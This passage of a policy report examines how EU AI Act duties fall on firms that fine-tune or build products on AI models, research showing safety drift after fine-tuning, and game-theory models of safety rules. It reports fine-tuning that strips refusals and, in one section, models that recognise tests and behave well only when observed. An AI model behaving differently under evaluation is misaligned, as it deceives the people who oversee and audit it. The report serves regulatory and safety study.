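Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore uses 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The threshold is a third of that, or 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Suppose the summarising company downloads this model and fine-tunes it on 5,000 notes with approved summaries, averaging 2,000 tokens each, and goes through them ten times. That makes 100 million tokens and 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP, which is 1/50,000 of the threshold. On a single H100 chip at $2 an hour, the fine-tuning would take about 29 hours and cost $58.

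| Further training of the 70-billion-parameter model | Compute (FLOP) | Share of the threshold | Chip rental |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million tokens | 4.2 × 10^19 | 0.002% | $58 |
| 50 billion tokens | 2.1 × 10^22 | 1% | $29,000 |
| 5 trillion tokens | 2.1 × 10^24 | 100% | $2.9 million |

Because the number of parameters is the same before and after, the rule in effect depends on whether the modifier trained on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer. The Commission chose a relative threshold partly to avoid discouraging people from modifying small models.

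If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold is instead a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other model. For our 70-billion-parameter model, the lower figure is about 63 times smaller than the threshold based on its actual compute. A firm planning a large modification would therefore have good reason to ask the developer how much compute was used to train the original model.

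A modifier that counts as a provider also has limited duties if the original model doesn't have systemic risk. It has to document only its own modification and training data, and doesn't have to evaluate the model. If the original model does have systemic risk, the modifier must notify the Commission and meet all the duties of Article 55, including evaluation. The Commission reasons that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the risk. If the modification is below the threshold, the original developer remains responsible for assessing systemic risk.

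The guidelines leave it somewhat unclear who has modified a model when a customer fine-tunes it on the upstream developer's servers. They say that control of the weights may be an important factor. If the upstream developer counts as the modifier, the result is still its own model, and the customer doesn't become a provider.

### What a compute test misses

The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the threshold and calls the rule "primarily forward-looking". A firm could therefore remove a model's safeguards for the price of a small fine-tuning run without becoming a provider. Under the rule Williams and colleagues sketch, the same firm would have duties if it knowingly altered the safeguards and the law covered the original model.

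The test also misses many gains in ability. If fine-tuning with 1% of the original training compute can improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, a 33% threshold is far too high to catch it. Adding tools and scaffolding may use no training compute. But a firm that trained a model on 5 trillion more tokens of Finnish and Estonian text might reach the threshold without making the model noticeably more dangerous.

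A compute threshold is still practical to apply, and this one spares almost every small business. But the underlying test is whether the model has changed significantly, so the Commission could perhaps argue that a dangerous modification counts even if it used little compute. Modifiers would find it hard to predict when the Commission might do so.

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, regardless of how much compute was used to develop or modify them. The ban covers providers that intend their systems to do this and those whose systems foreseeably do so without reasonable safeguards. A firm that fine-tunes an image generator for this purpose and sells an app based on it therefore breaks the law.

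### Duties on those who build high-risk products

Most EU testing duties for downstream firms come from the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. The European Commission's examples of these systems include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or assesses credit, and AI safety components in robot-assisted surgery. The provider of a high-risk system must test it before sale, against measures and thresholds chosen in advance to suit its purpose. The requirements also cover data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. These rules apply even if the provider never changed the underlying model, so a firm in Epic's position could have to test a product even if it had added only the prompt and the connection to patients' records.

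Our summarising software is less certain to count as high-risk. It would if it were a medical device that needed an outside assessment under EU product law. It might also count as a safety component of another medical device. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, explains that systems meant only to assist users or make a service more efficient don't perform a safety function. The company might describe its software that way. A regulator could reply that the definition also includes components whose failure endangers health, and that a missing transplant assessment could endanger a patient's health.

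Under Article 25 of the Act, a company that uses someone else's system can take on a provider's duties by selling it under its own brand, substantially modifying it, or converting it to a high-risk use, as Mills (2026) summarises in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*. For example, a hospital would be converting a general chatbot to a high-risk use if it began using it to decide which emergency patients to treat first.

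A modification is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. This definition has no compute threshold. If our software were a high-risk system and the hospital rewrote the prompt to make the software recommend treatments, the hospital would probably become the provider, even though it hadn't trained a model. Correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt would not have this effect.

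### The postponed high-risk duties

These duties don't apply yet. The Omnibus delayed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for listed high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. It delayed them by a year, to 2 August 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 25's rule on substantial modification is postponed too, because it is in the same part of the Act.

The European Union blames late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. According to the European Parliament's research service, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management. Without standards, a company would have to work out how much testing was enough. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the high-risk rules excessive and thinks the EU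 has bought time without fixing them.

A grace period delays the duties further for existing products. If a company sells the first copy of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling that system without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Replacing a retired model with a very different one might count as such a change. A version of our software launched in July 2028 could stay outside the rules for years, although systems intended for public authorities, which might include software for public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030. The grace period gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid major changes, even ones that would make the product safer.

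The exact duties for medical software are also unsettled. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where existing product laws give equal protection, and the AI Act's requirements can then be reduced for those products.

### When each firm blames the other

Critics object that shared duties let each firm blame the other. In the case of the misreported heart valve, the summarising company can blame the model, and the upstream developer can blame the fine-tuning or the prompt. Each might also have skipped a test because it assumed the other had done it.

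Comparing the model before and after modification could settle some of these disputes. Suppose the company runs the same 1,000 notes through both versions with the same prompt, and finds 20 serious errors from the original and 50 from the modified one. The company is responsible for the increase caused by its fine-tuning, but the upstream developer may still have to explain the original model's 20 errors. The company needs to run this comparison before the developer retires the original model, and keep the results.

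Some faults appear only when a particular model, prompt and set of records are combined, so someone must also be responsible for the whole product. For high-risk systems, the AI Act makes the system's provider responsible. If another firm becomes the provider under Article 25, the original provider no longer has that role for that system but must give the new provider information and reasonable technical access. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

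Suppliers of components, including general-purpose models, must also agree in writing with the provider on what information and help they will give it. The Omnibus added fines for breaching either of these duties. For a large company, the fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It isn't obvious how the written agreement would work for a company that has downloaded an open-weight model and never spoken to its developer.

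These rules address the objection reasonably well for high-risk systems, once they apply. But the AI Act imposes no general duty to test finished products outside that category, so a patient injured by one would have to rely mainly on liability law.

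## Do test results hold after a model is modified and built into a product?

A developer's safety tests can replace later testing only if the results still hold when the model is in use, for example in a hospital's clinical software. One test could then cover many products. Otherwise, the company selling the software has to test again, whatever the law requires of the developer. Researchers have mostly studied whether models still refuse harmful requests after fine-tuning.

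### Harmless data can weaken safeguards

In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's public interface. Their policy brief for HAI, Stanford University's AI institute, reports that ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, compromised the model's guardrails, and it then complied with requests to write malware and hate speech. That attack was deliberate, but they also found that fine-tuning on an ordinary set of instructions and answers, with nothing harmful in it, made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests.

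Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, think most well-intentioned developers probably don't know that their fine-tuned model is less safe. They also found that fine-tuning makes safety results less consistent, so a single test of the modified model may be misleading too.

A model's safety can drop suddenly during further training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, while training it on 5,000 ordinary instructions. Its safety score fell from about 5 to 4 early in training, then to below 1. A company that checked its model halfway through might have seen only the small early drop. The training used a tiny fraction of the compute at which the EU's guidelines would treat a company modifying a model as a provider.

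### Fine-tuned models on public hubs

In *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026) examined 100 fine-tuned models, including widely used medical and legal models and some that the researchers had adapted under controlled conditions. Fine-tuning for harmless purposes often produced large changes in safety, but not in a consistent direction. The same model frequently improved on one safety benchmark and got worse on another. The researchers conclude that rules centred on testing the original model can't manage the risks downstream.

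Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, looked more closely at 12 public variants of two small models, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B. They ran 15 benchmarks and combined the results into four scores out of 100. The table shows how the variants' average scores differed from those of the original, safety-trained models:

| Behaviour | Llama variants (8) | Qwen variants (4) |
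|---|---|---|
| Resisting harmful requests | 4.9 points worse | 0.7 points better |
| Refusing help with cyberattacks | 4.8 points worse | 2.3 points worse |
| Answering harmless requests | 2.6 points better | 20.1 points worse |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 9.5 points worse | 9.2 points worse |

The Llama average includes the version of the model from before Meta's safety training, which isn't really a downstream product. Leaving it out reduces the average loss on harmful requests from 4.9 points to 3.1. Some variants were unsafe by design. Somebody had altered one specifically to stop it refusing requests, yet it scored only 1.9 points lower, so the score may not capture everything a user would notice.

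Other variants improved on some safety tests. One Llama variant gained 6.2 points on harmful requests and 11.6 on cyberattacks. A Qwen variant gained 18.5 points on harmful requests but lost 29.7 on harmless ones, which suggests that it had begun to refuse more requests of both kinds. A hospital wouldn't consider that an improvement if the software refused to summarise notes about an overdose.

Han and Takahashi chose mostly well-documented models, so we can't use their averages to estimate the effect of a typical fine-tune. But the description of a model's purpose and safety on its page was a poor guide to its scores, so a buyer can't rely on it.

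### The same fine-tuning affects models differently

Public models differ in too many ways to isolate the cause of a change. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, therefore fine-tuned four models themselves, using the same procedure and harmless data on up to five subjects. They measured how often each model refused harmful requests, averaged over seven benchmarks. Refusals fell in 15 of the 16 combinations and stayed level in the other. The three subjects that they tried on all four models gave these refusal rates:

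| Model | Original | After mathematics | After coding | After general instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | 77.5% | 51.1% | 40.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | 72.5% | 13.6% | 33.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 70.1% | 47.2% | 43.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | 60.9% | 65.2% | 34.4% |

Safety held up fairly well after training on mathematics. Training on coding changed the order of the models, and Qwen3-4B, which had refused least often before, now refused most often. A software company that had picked the model with the best upstream score would have made the wrong choice. Seth and colleagues, of Lexsi Labs, ran each combination only once, so the small differences in the table may be due to chance, but the drop from 78.1% to 13.6% almost certainly isn't.

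Medical data also reduced refusals substantially, by 23.8 points in the larger Llama model and 15.7 in the smaller one. In a separate case study, the researchers trained the smaller model on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors to make a clinical assistant. Its score on medical exam questions fell only from 52.5% to 50.6%, but its refusals on one standard safety benchmark fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. Developers who checked only the medical score would have missed the drop in refusals. A repair that took under five seconds brought refusals back up to 72.0% without harming the medical score, so a firm that finds the problem can quickly fix part of it.

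Lost refusals matter much more in an assistant that answers whatever people type than in our summarising software, which may give a doctor no way to ask for anything dangerous. The summarising company has more reason to worry that fine-tuning could change what the model leaves out, which a refusal benchmark can't detect.

A second case study shows how a general test can miss the relevant harm. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions to help assess credit risk. On general safety benchmarks, its refusal rate fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. But when testers tried to get the model to break fair-lending rules, it never refused, and 95.8% of its answers justified decisions by characteristics such as sex or religion. The original model refused 8.3% of the time, and 66.7% of its answers justified decisions this way. Testing the original model on fair lending would therefore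 have given a useful warning, although it would have understated the problem in the finished product.

### English results may not apply in Portuguese

Many European customers would fine-tune and use a model in a language other than English. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) studied how such fine-tuning affects safety. They used a model to help write 1,000 harmless questions and answers, checked that none touched on safety, and translated them into eight other languages. Then they fine-tuned six small models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on one language at a time. Counting repeats and variations, they tested 357 models on 440 harmful requests, in English and in the language of the fine-tuning.

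Training Gemma-3-4B in English barely changed how often it complied with harmful requests in English. After training in Portuguese, it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese. Versions trained in languages other than English generally complied with fewer harmful requests in English, so an English test could have made a more dangerous model look safer.

The other models behaved differently. In the smaller Gemma-3-1B, compliance with harmful requests often doubled, whichever language the researchers tested, except after training in Irish. Every version of Llama-3.2-3B complied more often in English, but only about half complied more often in the language they were trained in. Qwen3-0.6B usually complied less often, but it also answered fewer harmless requests, so it may just have become a worse model.

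General ability didn't predict safety either. Some models became less safe while their scores on a general knowledge test stayed the same or fell slightly. The changes were sharper after one pass through the training data than after three, whereas the collapse in Qwen3-8B came late. Someone modifying a model therefore can't assume that a shorter training run is safer.

### The automatic graders exaggerate

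Hundreds of models produce too many answers for people to read, so these studies use another model to grade them. If fine-tuning changes the style of a model's answers, that change alone might lower the grader's safety scores, even if the answers are just as safe. *Lost in Refusal* (Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham, 2026) checked for this by comparing an automatic grader with human readers.

Researchers fine-tuned a small multilingual model, Tiny Aya Global, on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese, and gave it 291 harmful prompts. The share of Korean answers that the grader flagged rose from 5.2% to 17.9%. They detected no change in English. The Korean rise was about as large when they left Korean out of the fine-tuning data, so a firm's fine-tuning can affect a model's answers even in a language the data didn't include.

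Three native Korean speakers from outside the team then read answers without knowing which version of the model had written them. All three found that the fine-tuned model gave more unsafe answers, but they put the rise at 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 percentage points, compared with the grader's 14.1 for the same training run. In their judgement, about 40% to 75% of the measured rise was real. The share of answers to harmless Korean prompts that the grader flagged also rose by 5.5 points after fine-tuning, which suggests that it was reacting partly to style.

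One of the researchers also read Korean answers from this model and detected no significant rise, but the samples, of 94 and 145 prompts, were probably too small. Suppose the true rate of unsafe answers rises from 5% to 11%. With 100 answers in each sample, the expected counts are 5 before and 11 after, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than one time in ten. With 300 answers in each sample, the expected counts are 15 and 33, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large less than one time in a hundred. A small company that reads 100 answers after fine-tuning could easily miss a doubling of the rate of unsafe answers.

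The Korean correction can't be applied directly to other studies, because other graders and languages will have different errors. It is still a good reason to trust the direction of these results more than their exact size. The fourfold rise in Portuguese would be serious even if half of it came from grader errors.

Nikkumbh and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to summarise news articles, a task similar to our software's. Its summaries became closer to the reference versions, partly because they got shorter, but the share of flagged Korean answers still rose by 4.5 points. A company could therefore make its product less safe while improving how well it does its job.

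### Bias, truthfulness and privacy

Much less evidence exists on the everyday harms that broad testing would cover. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) compares several ways of choosing training data for fine-tuning. Training a model on coding examples made it better at Python but also raised its score on a benchmark of stereotypes. Medical training improved its answers to medical exam questions but lowered its score on a test of truthfulness, whichever existing method was used to choose the data. The paper's own method reduced the side effects but also some medical accuracy. In another of the paper's four settings, fine-tuning improved the behaviour the researchers were trying to protect.

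In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, researchers trained open models on 5,000 pairs of real customer-support messages about bookings. The average rate of clear refusals fell from 42.6% to single digits, and the damage was worst when the messages still contained personal details. Training on those details also made the models leak more information. An upstream developer can test whether its model recites phone numbers from the original training data, but not whether it will leak records that a customer adds later.

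Most of this research uses models with fewer than ten billion parameters, because they are cheap to train and their weights are public. Test results may hold better or worse for larger commercial models. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning, so more of its customers will have to adapt its models with instructions, data sources and tools.

### Errors that build up across a product

A finished product usually has many parts. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) use the word "cascade" for the way these parts affect one another. In their imagined example, an employee tells a company's mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". One component retrieves the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and a separate AI service classifies the case as a crisis. The chatbot's language model then receives a crisis plan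 and writes a reply that suits it, and the company ends up with a formal report about a passing moment of stress. Testing the language model alone would not have revealed the fault, because the model responded correctly to the plan it was given.

Simple arithmetic shows how small errors add up. Suppose our summarising software handles an important fact in four steps. It retrieves the right note 98% of the time, the model includes the fact in its summary 97% of the time, and a safety filter and a length limit each leave the fact in place 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the fact reaches the doctor in

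0.98 × 0.97 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 93.2%

of cases. The developer's test of the model would predict 30 omissions in every 1,000 summaries, but the product would make about 68.

Parts of a product can also correct one another. If the company adds a checker that catches half of all omissions, the number falls to about 34. But the checker's errors may not be independent of the summariser's. McDermid and colleagues suggest borrowing the idea of common-cause failure from older branches of safety engineering. This is when one underlying cause, such as a flood, disables several protections at once. If the summariser and the checker each miss 5% of important facts independently, both will miss only 0.25%. If they run on the same model and share its blind spots, both could miss as many as 5%, and an upstream developer can't know whether a customer will use its model for both.

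Neumann and Singh see limits to testing the whole product. Such a test might reveal the 68 omissions without showing which part caused them, and each firm can usually see only the parts it controls. They want auditors to trace how data changes as it passes between components. Their argument is conceptual and they report no measurements of their own, but they cite research in which performance declined along chains of small AI models.

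### What a model's score can say about a product

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) make this argument more formally in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*. They write a product's behaviour as *B = f(M, S, C)*, where *M* is the model, *S* is everything the product adds to it (such as instructions, tools and interface), and *C* is the setting, including the users and whoever supervises them. A test of *M* alone can't determine *B* unless *S* and *C* are fixed or make no difference.

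Their example is a pair of clinical products that use the same model. A doctor asks each about an interaction between two drugs. The first product passes the question to the model and returns its answer. The second makes the model ask about the patient's history, other medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. Any test of the model alone would give both products the same score, although the second is clearly safer.

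Vishwarupe and colleagues asked trained reviewers to check 16 benchmarks for eight features that matter when people use a model. None of the benchmarks measured whether an answer helps the user check it, for instance by citing a source or admitting uncertainty. In a hospital, if a summary linked each statement to the original note, a doctor could quickly discover that the cardiologist had called the patient's heart valve problem severe.

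They also tested three leading models with four sets of instructions. Reviewers scored 180 conversations without knowing which instructions the model had received. Instructions to help users verify answers raised one model to the maximum score and had no effect on another. Testing a prompt with one model is therefore weak evidence of how it will work with the next, which is a problem for any company whose supplier retires a model every year or two.

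This evidence shows that a model's score can mislead, but not how often it does. Some results carry over quite well. A model that can't write a working cyberattack won't learn to do so from a prompt about patients' notes, and a model that plays down women's needs will probably do so in many products unless somebody corrects it. The objection applies mainly when a company uses a model's good score as proof that its own product is safe.

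### Models that recognise a test

Even an unmodified model may behave differently after release, because models are increasingly able to distinguish tests from real use. Tests often have artificial features, such as an invented company, an implausibly convenient chance to misbehave or a question in the style of a published benchmark.

Suppose a model never breaks its instructions when it detects a test, but does so in 2% of other tasks. If it detects 80% of the tests, the developer will measure a rate of 0.4%, a fifth of the true figure. Running ten times as many tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the underestimate.

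Downstream tests are harder for a model to recognise as tests, because a trial on real patients' notes looks much more like ordinary work. Companies can also watch for problems once people are using the product. Recognition matters less for some upstream tests, such as checking whether a model recites a memorised phone number. It matters most in tests for deception and loss of control, where testers are looking for models that behave well only when observed.

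Test recognition could also distort comparisons before and after fine-tuning. If the original model recognised a safety test and the modified one didn't, refusals on the test would fall even if the two models behaved the same way in ordinary use. This seems less likely in the very small models that most of these studies used, but researchers would have to consider it when testing larger ones.

### Testing the worst case before release

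A developer can't test every future version of its model, but it can try to make the most dangerous version itself, as OpenAI did in August 2025 before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models. Developers had usually judged open models by how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this ignores what an attacker could do to the model after release.

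The OpenAI researchers fine-tuned the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They compared the fine-tuned model with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help to create a known threat.

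Fine-tuning substantially improved the model's results in biology. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. In tests with SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model. Fine-tuning made little difference in cybersecurity, where the model stayed behind o3. None of the models could complete a simulated attack on a network without hints.

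One biology test shows why the researchers didn't rely on the released version, which scored zero because it refused to answer. The fine-tuned version beat the human experts' score.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model had not reached the High level in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI also found that on most of the biology tests, some existing open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss, and it released the weights.

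Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available, because they didn't fine-tune the rival open models in the same way. They say they may also have underestimated what an attacker could achieve, because their training sets were small and they gave the model basic tools. They warn against looking only at the increase over existing models, since a series of releases could each add a little and together reach a dangerous level. Their reassuring results apply to a model from 2025, and the same exercise on an open model with the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos Preview would presumably be less reassuring.

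For dangerous skills, this method solves much of the problem of downstream changes. If a well-funded expert who is trying to make the model dangerous can't reach a given skill level, a hospital supplier that trains it on summaries almost certainly won't reach it by accident. The developer's result is then an upper limit for many later versions, until somebody finds a better training method or connects the model to much better tools.

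Worst-case testing doesn't work for safeguards. The researchers were able to reduce the model's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero while preserving its abilities, so in the worst case it refuses almost nothing. That result doesn't show how many refusals will remain after a particular company's harmless fine-tuning. A developer could help by running a few ordinary fine-tunes, say on medical, legal and coding data in several languages, and publishing the range of results. For the models that Seth and colleagues tested, the range would run from no loss to a loss of 64.5 points. A range that wide couldn't replace a customer's own test, but it would show the customer which test to repeat.

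### Which results carry over

A law could use these differences to decide who repeats which test:

| Type of harm | What carries over from the developer's test | What the downstream firm must repeat | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons or cyberattacks | Most of it, if the developer tested a worst-case version and left a safety margin | Tests after very large or specialised training, or after adding powerful tools | Moderate: one detailed study by a developer, in two fields |
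| Complying with harmful requests | Little after fine-tuning | A refusal test after each fine-tune, in every language the product supports | Strong that refusals often fall; weaker on how far, because of grading errors and small models |
| Refusing harmless requests | Little after fine-tuning | A sample of normal requests from the product's users | Moderate: large changes, but in few models |
| Bias | A bad result is a useful warning; a good one proves little | Paired cases from the product's own field, such as loans or care notes | Limited: a few experiments |
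| False or missing information | A rough idea of the model's reliability | A trial on real records with the final prompt and settings | Limited on fine-tuning; stronger on prompts and missing data, from trials such as San Diego's |
| Leaks of personal data | Results for the original training data, as a warning | Tests for leaks of any data the firm has added | Limited |
| Errors caused by combining components | Almost nothing | A test of the whole product, repeated when a major part changes | Strong in logic, with few measurements |
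| Deception and loss of control | Uncertain even for an unmodified model | Monitoring in real use, especially of products that act on their own | Weak, because the model may recognise the test |

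## Does a rule on one firm lead the other to do less?

If the law requires a software company to test its clinical product, the developer of the underlying model might test less, expecting the company to catch any faults. If the law instead requires the developer to test, the software company might skip its own trial on patients' notes.

In *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026) use game theory to study how each firm would respond to a safety rule. They find that a weak rule aimed mainly at downstream firms can make the finished product less safe than having no rule. This result comes from a simplified theoretical model of the market, not data from real companies.

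### How the game works

The game has one upstream developer and, in its basic form, one downstream firm. It proceeds in four steps:

1. A regulator announces a floor, meaning a minimum level of safety, for one firm, both or neither.
2. The developer invests in the safety of its model, or pulls out.
3. The downstream firm sees what the developer has done and adds more safety, or pulls out.
4. The product goes on sale, and the firms split the revenue in a fixed proportion.

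If either firm pulls out, both earn nothing. Safety here means any investment that makes harm less likely or less severe, such as a filter or extra training. Laufer and colleagues also let the firms invest in performance, but the main effect is easier to see with safety alone. The developer's profit is then

U_G = d × r × b₁ − c₀ × b₀²

and the downstream firm's profit is

U_D = (1 − d) × r × b₁ − c₁ × (b₁ − b₀)²

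The model's safety is b₀ when the developer hands it over, and the finished product's safety is b₁. Customers pay r for each unit of final safety, and the developer receives a share d of that revenue. c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety is for each firm. Costs rise with the square of the amount of work, so each further improvement costs more than the last.

The examples below apply these formulas with r, c₀ and c₁ all equal to 1 and the revenue split equally. The units are arbitrary, so only the comparisons matter.

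Without a rule, the developer and the downstream firm each add safety until a little more would cost that firm as much as its half of the extra revenue. Each adds 0.25, so final safety is 0.5 and each firm earns 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25² = 0.1875.

### When a weak rule backfires

Suppose the regulator now requires the downstream firm to sell a product with safety of at least 0.49, slightly less than the firms already achieve. The developer can stop investing. The downstream firm then has to supply all 0.49 itself, which leaves it a profit of 0.245 − 0.2401 = 0.0049. This is slightly better than pulling out, so the firm complies. The developer's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, and final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

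A somewhat lower floor reduces safety more. If the developer invests nothing and the downstream firm just meets a floor of f, the developer earns 0.5 × f, which is more than 0.1875 when f is above 0.375. The downstream firm earns 0.5 × f − f², so it stays in the market as long as f is no higher than 0.5. Every floor between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires. The worst is just above 0.375, where the product loses a quarter of its safety. Floors below 0.375 change nothing, because the developer would lose more revenue by relying on them than it would save.

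The range of harmful floors depends on how the firms split the revenue. Floors between 0.45 and 0.5 backfire if the developer receives 20%, and the range starts at about 0.30 if it receives 80%. A developer with a large share gains more from shifting the cost to its customer.

A strict rule on the downstream firm raises final safety instead of lowering it. With a floor of 1, the developer has to contribute about 0.29, because otherwise the downstream firm would lose money and pull out. Final safety doubles to 1, but the downstream firm makes no profit.

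The headline of Yildirim's 2026 article on the technology site Gizmodo, *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*, is therefore too broad. In this game, weak rules backfire only within a certain range and only if they bind the downstream firm, so a floor on the developer alone never backfires.

### Rules on the developer, or on both firms

If the regulator instead requires only the developer to reach 0.5, the developer doubles its contribution. The downstream firm still adds 0.25, so final safety rises to 0.75. The developer's profit falls to 0.125, while the downstream firm's rises to 0.3125 because it now sells a safer product at no extra cost.

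The best outcome for the two firms together comes from floors of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the finished product:

| Rule | Developer contributes | Downstream firm adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Downstream floor of 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| Upstream floor of 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
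| Downstream floor of 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Upstream floor of 0.5 and downstream floor of 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The firms spend 0.59 in total under the downstream rule and 0.50 under the joint rule, though both rules produce equally safe products. Dividing the work is cheaper because neither firm has to make the most expensive improvements alone.

A joint rule can raise both firms' profits because it enforces an agreement they could not rely on each other to keep. Suppose they each promised to contribute 0.5. Once the developer had done so, the downstream firm could contribute only 0.25 and earn 0.3125 instead of 0.25. This would leave the developer with a profit of only 0.125, so the developer, foreseeing this, would go back to contributing 0.25. Laufer and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people would both gain from cooperating but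 each has a reason to cheat. The joint rule removes the option of cheating, so Laufer and colleagues call it a "commitment device". Both firms would be willing to pay something to have it.

A very small requirement on the developer isn't enough to keep a downstream rule from backfiring. If the developer must contribute at least 0.1, downstream floors between 0.395 and 0.5 still reduce safety. No downstream floor reduces safety once the upstream floor reaches 0.25, the amount the developer would contribute without a rule. In this example, a law could therefore prevent backfiring just by holding developers to their current practice.

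### How general the result is

Laufer and colleagues prove two theorems for the full game, with both safety and performance. According to one, if both firms would invest in safety and performance without regulation, there is always some weak downstream floor that backfires. The condition for each firm is

k < min(√(c_p × c_s), c_p × r_s / r_p, c_s × r_p / r_s)

where c_p and c_s are the firm's costs for performance and safety, r_p and r_s are the revenue that each brings in, and k measures how much work on one raises the cost of the other. If k is too large, firms specialise in one or the other. A firm that would have invested only in performance has no safety effort to withdraw.

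As printed, this theorem puts the harmful floor just below the developer's contribution, which appears to be a mistake. In the example above, that floor would be just under 0.25, which the downstream firm would exceed anyway. But a floor just below the final safety level of 0.5 does backfire.

The other theorem covers rules on both firms. If the regulator sets the developer's floor slightly above what the developer already does, and raises the floor for the finished product by twice as much, both firms earn more and the product is safer. In the example, floors of 0.30 and 0.60 raise each firm's profit to 0.21. This theorem requires k to be within the same limit in either direction. If safety work makes performance much cheaper, the market may already give both firms enough reason to invest, and a rule might improve safety without raising their profits.

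The gains disappear if the rules become too strict. Profits peak at floors of 0.5 and 1, then fall back to 0.1875 per firm at floors of 0.75 and 1.5. With floors above 1 and 2, both firms would lose money, so there would be no product.

The researchers also solved the full game by computer for 105,651 combinations of floors. Harmful rules made up a small part of the total, roughly 1% of the searched range by the formulas above, although that share depends on how many very strict rules the search includes. A further 49,686 games varied the revenue split. Because firms might bargain to avoid the problem, the researchers let them choose the split that gave the highest total profit, the highest product of the two profits, or the most profit to whichever firm earned less. Some rules still backfired under each method, but only in a narrow range and with modest effects on safety. Joint rules that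 benefited both firms were much more common.

### Would downstream firms relax instead?

The more important worry about requiring developers to test broadly is that downstream firms would then do less. We can't learn much about this from the game, because its formulas rule out that response. Each unit of safety brings in the same revenue however safe the product already is, so the downstream firm always adds 0.25 unless its own floor requires more.

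Suppose customers instead pay less for each further improvement, so that total revenue is b₁ − b₁²/2. The other numbers stay the same. Without a rule, the developer contributes about 0.14 and the downstream firm adds 0.17, for a total of 0.31. If the law requires the developer to contribute 0.4, the downstream firm cuts its contribution by about 30%, to 0.12, but the finished product is still much safer, at 0.52.

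This is reassuring only if one firm's work can replace the other's. A developer's tests for gender bias may save the summarising company some work. But if the company also cancels its trial on real notes, nobody will notice that its prompt leaves out transplant assessments, however thorough the developer's tests were. A duty on the developer should therefore specify which of the company's tests it doesn't replace.

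### Where the assumptions may fail

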